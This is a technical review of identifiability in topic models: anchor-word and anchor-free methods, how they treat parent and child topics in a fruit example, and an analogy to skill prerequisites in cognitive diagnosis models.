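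To test correlation, the researchers divided the 100 topics into 10 groups and made the shares of topics in the same group vary together, with covariances of 0.05 and 0.1. Gibbs sampling handled the correlation best, but its errors also rose. With unlimited data, the new algorithm's error was the same as without correlation, so this kind of correlation only increases the number of documents needed. Arora and colleagues attribute the increase to a smaller γ. The groups resemble sibling topics without a parent, so the experiment does not test a parent topic with a constant share.

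The topics fitted to the real newspaper articles show how general vocabulary can persist in specific topics. Four of the algorithm's topics have top words that name the Lakers, Nets, Celtics and Knicks basketball teams or their players. All four also have "team" and "point" among their top six words, and their closest match among the Gibbs topics is the same general one, whose top words are "point", "game", "team", "play", "season" and "games". The algorithm also found a general topic with nearly the same words. This looks more like a parent with full children than a parent with remainder topics. One might expect this if the teams use general basketball vocabulary in different proportions, but noise could also produce it, and the researchers did not examine the topics as a hierarchy.

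### Which words the algorithm chooses

In large vocabularies, the farthest word is often unusual. Lee and Mimno (2014), in *Low-dimensional Embeddings for Interpretable Anchor-based Topic Inference*, ran the greedy method on 41,000 New York Times articles, and its first anchors included "cavalry", "biodiesel", "kingsley" and "mourners". They point out that the method favours words that appear in short, intense bursts, because these co-occur with the most distinctive sets of words.

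Rare words also have noisier rows, because each row is estimated from fewer co-occurring words. If a word has n independent observed co-occurrences, noise adds roughly 1/n to the expected squared length of its row, which moves the word farther from the origin. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (2016) warns that normalization can amplify noise in real text.

A poor anchor can produce a topic that resembles a parent. When the anchor is "cavalry", for example, most words have little connection with it, so the estimated probability that a word came from the "cavalry" topic hardly changes from one word to another. Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by the word's overall frequency, so the topic ends up close to the word frequencies of the whole corpus. On a collection of political blogs from 2008, 17 of the greedy method's 100 topics had "obama" as their most probable word, and another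 20 had "mccain", "bush", "iraq" or "palin". In a corpus about fruit, topics like these would be full of general fruit words, and we could easily mistake one for the root of a hierarchy.

Under these conditions, a real parent is especially easy to miss if its share barely varies. In the four-word example, if fruit's share alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 in both kinds of document, its anchor is only 0.01 from the line between "cider" and "peel". Each word needs about 7,500 independent companions before the noise in its row is typically as small as that gap. A rare word with a few hundred companions can easily be farther from that line by chance.

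Lee and Mimno instead place the words in three dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and use the words at the corners of the cloud as anchors. On the newspaper articles, the first anchors became "police", "bonds" and "business". On the blogs, the share of topics with a top word of their own rose from 66% to 86%. More general anchors might help with parent topics, but t-SNE does not preserve weighted averages, so a word at a corner of the new cloud may not be at a corner of the original.

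They also report that none of the methods they tried was particularly good at finding anchor words planted in artificial documents. They suggest that other words near the corners may work almost as well. This is consistent with the low errors in the experiments by Arora and colleagues, since a near-anchor can still give good topics. The chosen anchors are therefore weak evidence about which words are exclusive to a topic.

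Another approach is to look for a set of words that seldom occur together. He, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A New Anchor Word Selection Method for the Separable Topic Discovery*, search for the K words with the lowest total probability of occurring in pairs. They scored the resulting topics by coherence, which measures how often a topic's top words appear in the same documents. Their scores for the top ten words, where higher is better, were:

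| Corpus | LDA | Greedy anchors | Words that seldom co-occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS papers | −866.6 | −599.9 | −188.9 |
| Daily KOS blog | −949.1 | −864.2 | −450.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | −894.8 | −900.0 | −874.9 |
| Enron emails | −1,096.4 | −1,137.3 | −1,137.5 |

The improvement is large on the two smaller corpora and negligible on the others. Coherence is also computed separately for each topic, so it does not measure whether a parent is missing. And the criterion itself can exclude the parent. In the proportional example, suppose apple's own half is split equally between "cider" and "orchard", and banana's between "peel" and "plantain". Then "cider", "orchard" and "peel" have half the total co-occurrence of "fruit", "cider" and "peel", because "fruit" appears with the words of both children. The search would therefore prefer two anchors for apple and none for fruit.

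### Repairing the co-occurrence table

Some failures of the anchor-word algorithm come from the input rather than the choice of anchors. An exact co-occurrence table has no negative entries, adds up to 1, has rank at most K and has no negative eigenvalues. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Correlated Topic Modeling and Analysis via the Rectified Anchor Word Algorithm*, point out that a table estimated from real text almost never has all these properties. Their method, which builds on work from 2015, repairs the table before choosing the anchors:

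1. Keep only the K largest eigenvalues, and set any negative ones to zero.
2. Adjust all the entries by the same amount so that they add up to 1.
3. Replace negative entries with zero.
4. Repeat the cycle, because each step can partly undo the others. Five rounds are often enough.

The repaired table gives topics comparable to those from much slower simulation methods, and the algorithm also estimates how the topics are correlated. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2021) add in *On-the-Fly Rectification for Robust Large-Vocabulary Topic Inference* that the repair matters more when the vocabulary includes rare terms. It should therefore help with anchors like "cavalry".

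However, the repair can't resolve the ambiguities in the four fruit corpora. Their exact tables already have all the required properties, so the repair leaves them unchanged. If a parent's share is constant and we request three topics, the third eigenvalue contains only noise, and the repair may preserve it as if it were a topic.

Preparing the vocabulary can damage a hierarchy further. Lee and colleagues note that removing words found in a majority of documents is known to improve topics, and He and colleagues remove words found in more than 80% of documents. In a collection about fruit, this could delete "fruit" and "ripe", leaving only words specific to the child topics. He and colleagues also drop stop words and rare words, and the Enron vocabulary shrinks from 28,102 words to 3,607. It is worth checking which words preprocessing removed before concluding that a parent topic has no anchor.

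### A different use of "anchor word"

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Topic Modeling via Anchor Word Clustering and Path Guidance* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines anchor words with an explicit hierarchy, but it uses the term "anchor word" differently. Its neural network arranges topics in layers, from specific to general. The network represents words and topics as vectors and clusters the words separately for each layer. A topic's anchor word is its most probable word after this clustering.

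An anchor word in this model need not be exclusive to one topic. The model calculates probabilities with a softmax, which always gives positive values, so every topic gives some probability to every word and none has an exact anchor. The clustering encourages topics in the same layer to have different words, but it does not do this for a parent and child, which are in different layers. The model also uses each child's anchor to help predict its parent, whereas an anchor word as Arora and colleagues define it would indicate the child and not the parent.

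Liu and colleagues compared their model with seven others on newsgroup posts, conference papers and Wikipedia articles. Their model's topics were the most coherent on all three. Its parent and child topics were the most closely related on the newsgroups and narrowly second on the other two. These results are useful to someone who wants a readable hierarchy, but they don't show whether the model recovers a true one. Another of their measures is based on the assumption that general topics should be closer to the corpus's overall word frequencies. The spurious topics that "cavalry" and similar anchors produce would look suitably general by that measure.

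No one appears to have published a test of an anchor-word algorithm on documents generated from a known topic tree. Such a test would have to compare the output with both full child topics and remainder topics, since an algorithm could recover one set perfectly and score badly against the other.

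## Identifying topics without anchor words

Anchor words are one way to rule out blended topics, and several papers replace them with weaker assumptions. Some of these still concern the words that topics share, and others concern the documents, such as the assumption that every topic has at least one document that contains no other topic. When topics are nested with proportional inheritance, assumptions about words lead to remainder topics, while assumptions about documents lead to full child topics. The calculations below for fruit, apple and banana apply published definitions but are not published results.

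### A combination of words for each topic

In *Intersecting Faces*, Ge and Zou (2015) require each topic to have a unique combination of words rather than a single unique word. They call this condition subset separability and point out that it holds exactly when, for any two topics, each uses some word that the other does not.

A parent topic can pass this test without an anchor word. In the four-word example where the apple topic lacks "fruit" and the banana topic lacks "ripe", only the fruit topic contains both words. In the triangle whose corners are the three topics, "fruit" lies on the side between the fruit and banana topics, and "ripe" lies on the side between the fruit and apple topics. These sides meet at the fruit corner, so we can locate that corner even though no word lies there. Ge and Zou illustrate their condition with the same arrangement.

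The test fails if even one child inherits its parent's whole vocabulary, because the parent then has no word that the child lacks. But if every child leaves out a few words, the test is much easier to pass than the anchor-word condition. Suppose a parent has 200 words and 20 children, and each child leaves out each word independently with probability 0.05. The chance that every child leaves out at least one word is about 99.9%, while the chance that they all leave out the same word, as an anchor word for the parent would require, is practically zero.

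Ge and Zou's algorithm, Face-Intersect, finds the topics as follows:

1. Try to write each word's point as a weighted average of other words' points. If the word lies on a face of the shape (a side, in the case of a triangle), only words on the same face can contribute, so they reveal where the face is.
2. Discard any face that has too few words near it.
3. Look for topics where the remaining faces meet.
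4. Find any other topics by searching for anchor words, then solve for the topic matrix.

The guarantee for this algorithm requires more than subset separability. Each side the algorithm uses must have at least three words on it, with one between two others, so the guarantee does not cover the four-word example. The words on a side must also be at different points. If banana used the words that apple leaves out in exactly fruit's proportions, they would all share one point, which isn't enough to determine the side's direction. Changing the proportions therefore helps this algorithm, although it can prevent an anchor-word factorization.

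Ge and Zou write that the factorization is unique when their conditions hold. As with anchor words, this can only mean unique among factorizations that meet the conditions. The noise their theorem tolerates shrinks with the fourth power of a measure of how far the weight matrix is from losing rank, so a parent topic whose share barely varies is still hard to find.

They also prove that a factorization is subset-separable if its triangle is the smallest that can enclose the words. Full child topics never give the smallest triangle. In the proportional example with λ = 0.5 and equally common single-topic documents, the fruit corner can move inwards to the point that "fruit" and "ripe" share, and the triangle will still enclose every word. This halves the triangle's area and turns the full child topics into remainder topics.

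### Words spread widely enough

In *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos use a condition that depends on how widely the words are spread between the topics. Let x be any vector with one entry per topic for which Ax has no negative entries. The topic matrix A is sufficiently scattered if every such x meets two requirements:

- its length is at most the sum of its entries;
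- its length equals that sum only if x has at most one nonzero entry.

Dividing each word's row in A by its sum gives the word's profile across the topics. With three topics, the profiles lie in a triangle, with any anchor words at its corners. The condition requires the convex hull of the profiles to contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. With more topics, the circle becomes a ball.

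Full inheritance always violates this condition. The circle touches each side of the triangle at its midpoint, and the midpoint opposite the apple corner is half fruit, half banana and no apple. Only words absent from apple can average to this point. If apple inherits all of fruit's words, every word absent from apple is also absent from fruit, so no average of these words can be half fruit. With more topics, the ball touches the face opposite apple at the point that weights all the other topics equally, and the same argument applies. This argument also shows that a sufficiently scattered topic matrix is always subset-separable.

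The algebra gives the same result. Under proportional inheritance, removing the inherited vocabulary from apple corresponds to an x with entries −λ for fruit and 1 for apple. When λ is 0.5, x has length 1.12, but its entries sum to only 0.5.

To identify the topics, Huang and colleagues start from the word co-occurrence table ARAᵀ, as Arora and colleagues do. Of all the factorizations of this table, they choose the one where R, the topics' own co-occurrence table, has the determinant closest to zero. If A is sufficiently scattered and the word table's rank equals the number of topics, this recovers A exactly, apart from the order of the topics. The proof is short:

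1. Any other topic matrix that fits the table has the form AB, where B is invertible and each of its columns adds up to 1. Its version of R has determinant det R/(det B)², so it can match or beat the original only if |det B| is at least 1.
2. AB has no negative entries, so the condition on A limits the length of each column of B to 1.
3. The size of a determinant can't exceed the product of the column lengths, so |det B| is at most 1.
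4. |det B| is therefore exactly 1, which requires every column to have length 1. By the second requirement, each column then has a single nonzero entry, so B only reorders the topics.

We can apply the same criterion to the fruit corpora, assuming unlimited data and topic shares that vary enough:

| How the children inherit | Topics with the smallest determinant |
|---|---|
| Proportional inheritance | Fruit is correct, apple is only "cider", banana is only "peel" |
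| Changed proportions (0.3 and 0.2) | Fruit is correct, apple is 1/6 "fruit" and 5/6 "cider", banana is 1/6 "ripe" and 5/6 "peel" |
| Each child leaves out one parent word and uses the other less than fruit does | All three are correct |
| Each child leaves out one parent word and uses the other as much as fruit does | Infinitely many sets of topics tie |

In effect, the criterion subtracts as much of the parent from each child as it can. Under proportional inheritance with λ = 0.5, this makes the determinant of R 16 times smaller than for full child topics. When children inherit the parent's vocabulary in changed proportions, the criterion improves on the anchor-word algorithm, where noise determined which child kept some general vocabulary. It gives a single solution that treats the children alike and recovers the parent exactly.

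When each child topic leaves out one of the parent's words, the corpus has no anchor-word factorization, but the criterion can still recover all three topics. The published theorem covers this case only if each child gives its inherited word less than half the probability that fruit, the parent topic, gives it. The direct calculation shows that any probability lower than fruit's is enough. If the probabilities are equal, we get the example in which noise determined the anchor-word algorithm's choices.

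The criterion can't recover a parent topic that is the average of its children, or one whose share is a fixed combination of their shares. In both cases, the co-occurrence table's rank is lower than the number of topics.

### Tests of the anchor-free criterion

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm, AnchorFree, on random topic matrices with 1,000 words, 5 to 30 topics and about half of the entries set to zero. Given exact co-occurrence tables, the total squared error in the topic matrix was at most about 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.016 to 0.75 for four anchor-word methods. The theorem applies to the best possible solution, which AnchorFree is not guaranteed to find, although it did in these tests. Random zeros are a favourable case because any two of these topics each have about 250 words that the other lacks, whereas a parent with full inheritance has no words that its child lacks.

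They also used news articles that editors had assigned to a single category. In each trial they picked some categories at random, fitted one topic per category, and measured how well the topics sorted the articles. The table compares AnchorFree with the best of the four anchor-word methods:

| Collection | Categories | Best anchor-word method | AnchorFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT2 (9,394 articles) | 3 | 75% | 98% |
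| TDT2 | 10 | 59% | 85% |
| TDT2 | 25 | 47% | 74% |
| Reuters (8,293 articles) | 3 | 69% | 79% |
| Reuters | 10 | 52% | 59% |
| Reuters | 25 | 37% | 47% |

In one trial with five categories, "lewinsky" was a leading word in three of the topics found by Arora and colleagues' algorithm, including one about a basketball final. It was a leading word in only one of the topics found by AnchorFree.

Results on other measures were less consistent. An anchor-word method called XRAY had the most coherent topics on Reuters at every size. With 25 categories of TDT2, AnchorFree's topics shared about twice as many leading words as those of the best competitor. The researchers count this overlap against a method, but related topics may rightly share words. Since the categories had no hierarchy, the experiment does not show whether AnchorFree can find parent topics.

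### Joint irreducibility

Another way to avoid anchor words is to stop treating words as separate items. In *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models*, Katz-Samuels and Scott consider topics that are distributions over any space, such as a space of word vectors. They assume that the topics are jointly irreducible, which is Ding's irreducibility requirement applied to any space.

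For a finite vocabulary, this condition is again equivalent to separability, so it doesn't allow any more nesting than separability does. The full apple topic and the fruit topic violate it because apple's remainder topic is a weighted sum of the two with a negative weight on fruit.

For continuous distributions, topics can be jointly irreducible even if none has a region to itself. Katz-Samuels and Scott give the example of Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same variance and different means. Two such topics are jointly irreducible, but a parent and two children are not if the parent's mean lies between the children's. Suppose that fruit has mean 0, apple has mean −1 and banana has mean 1, all with variance 1. The average of the apple and banana curves is 61% fruit and 39% another distribution, so the three topics are not jointly irreducible. The same problem arises whenever the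 parent's mean lies in the convex hull of its children's means. A child that is a mixture of its parent and another distribution also violates the condition, whatever space the topics are in.

Katz-Samuels and Scott explicitly require the topics to be maximal, meaning that every other set of topics that fits the documents lies within their convex hull. Anchor-word methods make the same choice implicitly. Katz-Samuels and Scott prove that no maximal topic can contain a scaled-down copy of another topic, or of a mixture of the others. The full apple topic contains a scaled-down copy of the fruit topic, so this requirement excludes it before we look at any text. The requirement determines which topics we get, but it is not evidence that writers use the remainder topics.

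### Documents spread widely enough

Chen and colleagues instead treat documents as points and topics as the corners of a shape around them, and look for the shape with the smallest volume. They call the topics identifiable if no other shape with the same number of corners contains all the documents and has equal or smaller volume.

The simplest way to guarantee this is for every topic to have a pure document. The pure documents are then the corners, so any shape that encloses them is at least as large. But a weaker assumption is enough. Chen and colleagues prove that the topics are identifiable if the weight matrix W is sufficiently scattered and the topic matrix has full rank. Huang and colleagues place the same scattering condition on words, but here the documents' topic shares have to surround the ball.

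The topic matrix only needs full rank, so the topics can share any number of words. Fruit, full apple and full banana meet this condition under proportional inheritance whenever λ is below 1. For three topics, six documents can be enough, and none needs to be pure. Each pair of topics needs two documents that mix only those topics, with each topic supplying more than two thirds of the words in one of them.

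Consider again the corpus in which a third of the documents are entirely about fruit, a third are half "cider", and a third are half "peel", with all the remaining words split evenly between "fruit" and "ripe". It satisfies an assumption about words if we use remainder topics, and an assumption about documents if we use full child topics:

| | Anchor words | Pure documents |
|---|---|---|
| Apple topic | "cider" only | half "cider", a quarter each "fruit" and "ripe" |
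| Description of an apple document | half fruit, half apple | entirely apple |
| Area of the triangle with the topics as corners | 4 times the smallest | smallest possible |

Each assumption gives a unique answer, but the answers differ. Inherited shares from 0 to 0.5 fit these documents. Assuming anchor words selects 0, while minimizing the volume selects 0.5. Chen and colleagues make the related general observation that the condition of Huang and colleagues leads to topics with the largest volume, while their own condition leads to the smallest.

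The argument about the midpoint of a side also applies to documents, so for any two topics, each must occur in some document that omits the other. Remainder topics fail this condition if every document about apples also contains general fruit vocabulary, because the nesting is then in the weight matrix. Full child topics can meet it, because the apple topic already includes that vocabulary and a document about apples can be described without a separate fruit component. Their nesting is in the topic matrix, where it breaks the condition on words instead.

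Minimum volume can also exaggerate how much a child topic inherits from its parent. Suppose the true apple topic takes half of its probability from fruit, but documents that use it are at most 60% apple, and the rest is always fruit. If the same is true of banana and some documents are only about fruit, the smallest triangle has the purest documents at its corners. The recovered apple topic then takes 70% of its probability from fruit.

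### The cost of using documents

Chen and colleagues estimate the topics from real documents by averaging the likelihood over all possible topic shares, treating every mixture as equally likely. A larger triangle spreads this probability over more mixtures that no document uses, so it has a lower likelihood. For long documents, maximizing the likelihood becomes equivalent to finding the smallest triangle that contains them. This method is the same as fitting LDA with a uniform prior on the shares, so this version of LDA should favour full child topics when the documents are long and varied enough.

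Finding the edge of a noisy cloud of documents is difficult. Chen and colleagues' bound on the error is proportional to √(log(max(n, d))/n), where n is the number of words per document and d is the number of documents, so adding documents does not reduce it. Methods that assume anchor words can reach an error proportional to 1/√(nd), so a larger collection can compensate for short documents. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the slower rate is unavoidable, but they note that even in a one-dimensional version of the problem with a known noise distribution, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log d).

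The bound also requires every word to have at least some minimum probability in every topic. This rules out anchor words, even for leaf topics. The assumption fits hierarchies like Eshima and Mochihashi's, where every topic contains every word, better than it fits the fruit example. The identifiability theorem does not need it.

In simulations with three words and three topics, the spread of the documents mattered more than their number. The method failed to recover the topics from 1,000 documents that were all near the centre of the triangle or all in one corner. With six well-spread documents of about 2,000 words each, it recovered them accurately. A more realistic simulation used a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 200 documents of about 20,000 words each. With a uniform prior, the error was 4% to 5% of the error from a random guess, whichever of three distributions generated the shares. With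 other priors, it was up to 7.5%. These documents are much longer than most news articles, so the simulations don't show how well the method separates a parent from its children in ordinary text.

### Building a hierarchy from the top down

All of these conditions apply to a flat list of topics. *Scalable and Robust Construction of Topical Hierarchies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2014) instead builds the hierarchy into the model. Only leaf topics generate words. For each word in a document, the model in effect starts at the root and chooses one child after another until it reaches a leaf. Each document has its own probabilities for choosing among the children of every topic, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A parent's word distribution is the weighted average of its children's.

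The method starts at the root and works as follows:

1. Count how often pairs and triples of words occur in the same document.
2. Use the Dirichlet assumption to subtract the part of these counts that comes from mixing different topics. The remainder is a weighted sum with one term for each child topic.
3. Use the pair counts to rescale the triple counts, so that the terms become perpendicular to one another.
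4. Find the terms one at a time by repeated multiplication, subtracting each before looking for the next.
5. Divide the words in each document among the children by Bayes' rule, then repeat the process for each child.

Triple counts replace anchor words as the way to identify the topics. Pair counts alone also fit blended topics, but triple counts rule these out if the child topics are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Apple and banana can therefore share every word, as long as they use the words in different proportions. Given exact counts, the number of children and the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, the method recovers the children of a one-level tree exactly. Each recovered child topic includes general words, because the model has no separate topic for them. A document about fruit in general is therefore modeled as a mixture of apple and banana,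 unless we add a leaf for general writing.

Wang and colleagues claim exact recovery for deeper trees too, but this does not seem to follow from their model. If the root's children are fruit and vegetables, the formula for pair counts treats two words that come from fruit in the same document as independent draws from the overall fruit topic. In the model, however, both words depend on that document's proportions of apple and banana. If each document's fruit words come mostly from one of the two, "cider" and "peel" will rarely occur together, while the formula predicts that they often will. The formula becomes accurate when all documents divide fruit between apple and banana in nearly the same proportions, but then there is too little variation to tell the two topics apart.

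The Dirichlet assumption is also restrictive within a single level. Huang and colleagues object that methods based on triples need topics to be uncorrelated, while subjects such as politics and economics are correlated. Sibling topics in a hierarchy are often correlated too. Huang and colleagues add that reliable triple counts require much more text than pair counts.

Wang and colleagues report that the method builds hierarchies several orders of magnitude faster than the alternatives, which can need hundreds or thousands of passes through the data. The conference version, *Towards Interactive Construction of Topical Hierarchy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2015), uses this speed to let people correct the hierarchy by splitting, merging and moving topics while they explore a collection. Changing one branch does not affect the topics in the others, and repeating an operation gives nearly identical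 results.

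## A proved case: skills that require other skills

The nesting problem also arises in educational testing, where there are published theorems about it. A student who can multiply can normally also add, just as a document about apples is also about fruit. Gu and Xu (2019), in *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models*, work out what can be learned from test answers when some skills are prerequisites for others. Skills correspond to topics, students to documents, and test items to words.

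### Items, skills and prerequisites

The model starts with a table that has one row per item and one column per skill. An entry is 1 if the item needs the skill and 0 if it doesn't. Each student either has or lacks each skill. Under the rule that Gu and Xu mainly study, a student's ideal response to an item is correct exactly when they have all the skills it needs. Students who have all those skills sometimes slip, and students who lack any of them sometimes guess correctly. Each item has its own slipping and guessing rates, and the only restriction is that students with all the needed skills must be more likely to answer correctly than the rest.

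One skill is a prerequisite for another if no student has the second without the first. Prerequisites rule out many combinations of skills. Six skills allow 64 combinations, for example, but only 7 if the skills form a chain. Gu and Xu assume that, for each remaining combination, some students have exactly those skills.

The counterpart of an anchor word is an item that needs only one skill. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models*, call such an item a pure node and compare the assumption that every skill has one to the anchor-word assumption. They also show that without single-skill items, students' answers may not determine which skills each item needs. Suppose a test has three items, and each needs a different pair of three skills. Students with at most one skill should fail every item, those with two should pass one item, and those with all three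 should pass everything. A test with one single-skill item for each skill would produce the same answers if no student had exactly two skills.

Lin and Xu prove that some tables without single-skill items can be recovered, and they give an algorithm that checks whether a table is one of them. Even for those tables, we learn only the combined share of students with the same ideal responses. Their theorem also requires the population to include every group of students that the items could distinguish, and prerequisites can eliminate some of these groups.

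### Two tables with the same answers

Gu and Xu give an example in which skill 1 is a prerequisite for skills 2 and 3. To make it concrete, let skill 1 be addition, skill 2 multiplication and skill 3 averaging (the labels are not in the paper). The table shows the ideal responses to three items, where 1 means a correct answer:

| Student's skills | Item needing addition | Item needing multiplication | Item needing addition and multiplication |
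|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition and multiplication | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition and averaging | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical because only a student who could multiply but not add would answer these items differently, and the hierarchy excludes such students. The same is true of an item that lists averaging and one that lists addition and averaging.

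Now compare two tests with three items each. In the first, each item lists a single skill, so its table is the identity matrix. In the second, each item also lists the prerequisites of its skill:

| Item | Skills listed in the identity matrix | Skills listed in the prerequisite matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | addition | addition |
| 2 | multiplication | addition, multiplication |
| 3 | averaging | addition, averaging |

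Each student has the same ideal responses under both tables. The same is true under two more tables, in which only one of the last two items lists addition. We couldn't choose between the four tables even if we knew every slipping and guessing rate and the share of students with each combination of skills.

Gu and Xu call such tables equivalent under the hierarchy and single out two in each group. The sparsified table omits a skill from an item whenever the item also lists another skill that requires it. The densified table adds every missing prerequisite. For example, an item that lists all three skills keeps only multiplication and averaging in the sparsified table. The two tables resemble descriptions of a corpus by remainder topics and by full child topics.

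### What the answers determine

Gu and Xu's first theorem gives three conditions on a table with K skills:

- **A:** For each skill, the sparsified table has an item that lists only that skill.
- **B:** Each skill appears in at least three items of the sparsified table.
- **C:** If we set aside one item per skill from condition A and densify the others, no two skills have the same column.

If the table meets these conditions, the distribution of answers determines the ideal responses, the slipping and guessing rates, and the share of students with each combination of skills. The conditions are sufficient for any hierarchy, and they are also necessary if there is no hierarchy. A test of the arithmetic skills needs at least eight items to satisfy all three conditions, and Gu and Xu give an eight-item example.

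Condition A is weaker than requiring single-skill items in the original table. It can hold even if every multiplication item also needs addition, because sparsifying removes addition from those rows. But condition A is necessary under any hierarchy. For example, if every item that needs multiplication also needs averaging, students who can only add and students who can add and multiply have the same ideal response to every item, so we can learn only the two groups' combined share.

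The same argument works for any skill that violates condition A, if we compare a student who has only that skill's prerequisites with one who also has the skill. In their proof, Gu and Xu instead compare the second student with one who has no skills. That comparison fails if some item tests only a prerequisite, but their conclusion still holds.

Even when we know the ideal responses, we may not know the prerequisites. Suppose that, apart from guesses and slips, everyone who passes the multiplication items also passes the addition items. This could be because nobody can multiply without being able to add, in which case the hierarchy is in the students' skills. Or some students may be able to multiply but not add, and fail the multiplication items because these also require addition, in which case the hierarchy is in the items. Topics have a similar ambiguity, since nesting can be in the weight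 matrix or the topic matrix.

To rule out the second explanation, we need to know that certain items test only one skill each. Gu and Xu prove that if the original table has such an item for every skill, and we know which items these are, conditions A to C let us recover the hierarchy. They also prove that an arbitrary hierarchy can't be identified unless the original table has a single-skill item for every skill. Knowing these items lets us recover the sparsified and densified tables, but we still can't tell which equivalent table describes the other items.

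*Learning Latent and Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Ma, Ouyang and Xu, 2021) estimates the number of skills, the item table and the hierarchy together from students' answers. It reports good results in simulations and on educational data. However, if an item needs all its listed skills, the answers can't distinguish between equivalent tables, whichever estimation method is used. If an estimated table lists addition for a multiplication item, that may therefore be a result of the method rather than evidence about the item.

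### How many items each skill needs

A hierarchy can reduce the number of items a test needs. Gu and Xu find the exact requirements when we know the item table and every item lists all the prerequisites of its skills. The minimum for each skill, counted in the sparsified table, depends on the skill's place in the hierarchy:

| Place in the hierarchy | Minimum items | What the other skills tell us |
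|---|---|---|
| Isolated: no prerequisites, and not required for anything | 3 | Nothing certain |
| Top: required for other skills, but has no prerequisites | 2 | Some students must have it |
| Bottom: has prerequisites, but is not required for anything | 2 | Some students must lack it |
| Intermediate: has prerequisites and is required for other skills | 1 | Some students must have it, and others must lack it |

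These minimums, condition A and one further requirement are together necessary and sufficient. The further requirement is that, after we set aside one item per skill as in condition C, no two isolated skills appear in exactly the same remaining items.

Counting the unknowns in a test of an isolated skill alone shows why the skill needs three items. With two items, the answers provide three independent numbers: the shares of students who pass both items, only the first, and only the second. But there are five unknowns: the share of students with the skill, and a slipping rate and a guessing rate for each item. With three items, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns.

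For a top skill such as addition, the results of students who can multiply show how often capable students pass an addition item, because anyone who can multiply can add. Suppose this rate is 80%, and 50% of the students who can neither multiply nor average pass the item. Perhaps half of this second group can add and the others guess correctly 20% of the time, or perhaps a quarter can add and the others guess correctly 40% of the time. We can't tell which is true from one item, but we can from two, because we also see how often the same students pass both.

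A bottom skill is the reverse case. Students who lack its prerequisite must lack the skill too, so we can learn the guessing rate from their results. For an intermediate skill we have both kinds of information, so one item is enough. The calculation treats the students' other skills as known, but in a real test we have to infer them from the other items.

Gu and Xu apply these minimums to four hierarchies of six skills. Their designs have 8 items for a chain, 8 for paths that split and rejoin, 10 for a tree with three bottom skills, and 12 for one top skill with five bottom skills. They describe all four designs as minimal, but the last two can be shorter because an item that requires all six skills counts towards every bottom skill at once. By their theorem, 8 items are enough for each hierarchy: one for each skill with its prerequisites, a second for the top skill, and one that requires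 all six skills. Without a hierarchy, their conditions require at least 10 items for six skills.

### An English grammar test

Gu and Xu use the grammar section of the Examination for the Certificate of Proficiency in English, a University of Michigan test for advanced non-native speakers, as a real example. It has 28 items and covers three skills:

- lexical rules, such as which arguments a verb takes;
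- cohesive rules, which link the parts of a sentence or text;
- morphosyntactic rules, which govern how words are formed and combined into phrases.

Henson and Templin constructed the item table, which lists the skills each item requires. For example, it lists only cohesive rules for an item that asks which preposition completes a sentence about leaning over a counter. Templin and Hoffman later analysed the answers of 2,922 examinees and found evidence that lexical rules are a prerequisite for cohesive rules, and cohesive rules for morphosyntactic rules. Under this chain, only four of the eight possible combinations of skills can occur.

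| Skill | Items listing only this skill in the original table | Items listing this skill in the sparsified table |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical rules | 10 | 10 |
| Cohesive rules | 4 | 5 |
| Morphosyntactic rules | 5 | 13 |

The other nine items in the original table list two skills each. In a chain, one of any two skills is a prerequisite for the other, so sparsifying leaves each of these items with only one skill. Seven of them, for example, list lexical and morphosyntactic rules and keep only morphosyntactic rules. The test easily satisfies condition B, and Gu and Xu report that it satisfies A and C as well.

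The answers still can't confirm some details of the original table. If the hierarchy is correct and each item needs all its listed skills, the seven items would have the same ideal responses whether or not they needed lexical rules. Someone has to examine the questions to determine that they do. The theorem also doesn't show that the hierarchy is real. For that, we rely on Templin and Hoffman's analysis and on the experts who decided which items test a single skill.

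### From skills to topics

The "and" rule, under which an item needs all its skills, is unnatural for words because a word doesn't need several topics at once. The "or" rule, under which any one of the listed skills is enough, is a closer match. Lin and Xu mention that it is used in text analysis, where a document contains a word if any of its topics includes that word. Gu and Xu show that the "or" rule is equivalent to the "and" rule with the hierarchy reversed and every "has" exchanged with "lacks", so their results for a known table also apply to the "or" rule.

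In the fruit example, suppose every document about apples is also about fruit. If "ripe" belongs to the fruit topic, it already appears in every apple document. Adding "ripe" to the apple topic doesn't change the documents, so we can't tell whether apple inherits it. Adding "cider" to the fruit topic would change them, because the word would then appear in every document about fruit. The entries we can't determine are therefore exactly the inherited vocabulary.

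This result concerns whether words are present, not how often they occur. A table of zeros and ones can't show that "ripe" is less frequent in the apple topic than in the fruit topic, so it can't represent the changes in proportion that can rule out an anchor-word factorization. The number of alternatives also differs, since the three arithmetic items have four equivalent tables while a topic can have infinitely many possible inherited shares.

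The ambiguity can even disappear when yes-or-no skills combine additively. Suppose students with neither addition nor multiplication pass an item 20% of the time, students with only addition pass 50% of the time, and students with both pass 90% of the time. An item that depends only on multiplication can't produce three different rates, so with enough other items to identify the students' skills, we could tell that this one also depends on addition. Gu and Xu give sufficient conditions for such models, but not the exact minimum requirements. Topics also combine additively, but the ambiguity remains because a document's topic shares, unlike a student's yes-or-no skills, can adjust to compensate for a change in the topics.

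Allowing degrees of skill brings the model closer to topic shares. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (Wu, Martinková and Erosheva, 2026) studies a model in which each student has a level between 0 and 1 for every skill. On each item, the student has each skill with a probability equal to that level, independently of the other skills. A student with levels of 0.8 for addition and 0.5 for multiplication has the skill for an item that requires only multiplication 50% of the time, but has both skills for an item that requires both only 40% of the time. The two items are no longer equivalent, because a student can have multiplication without addition on a given item.

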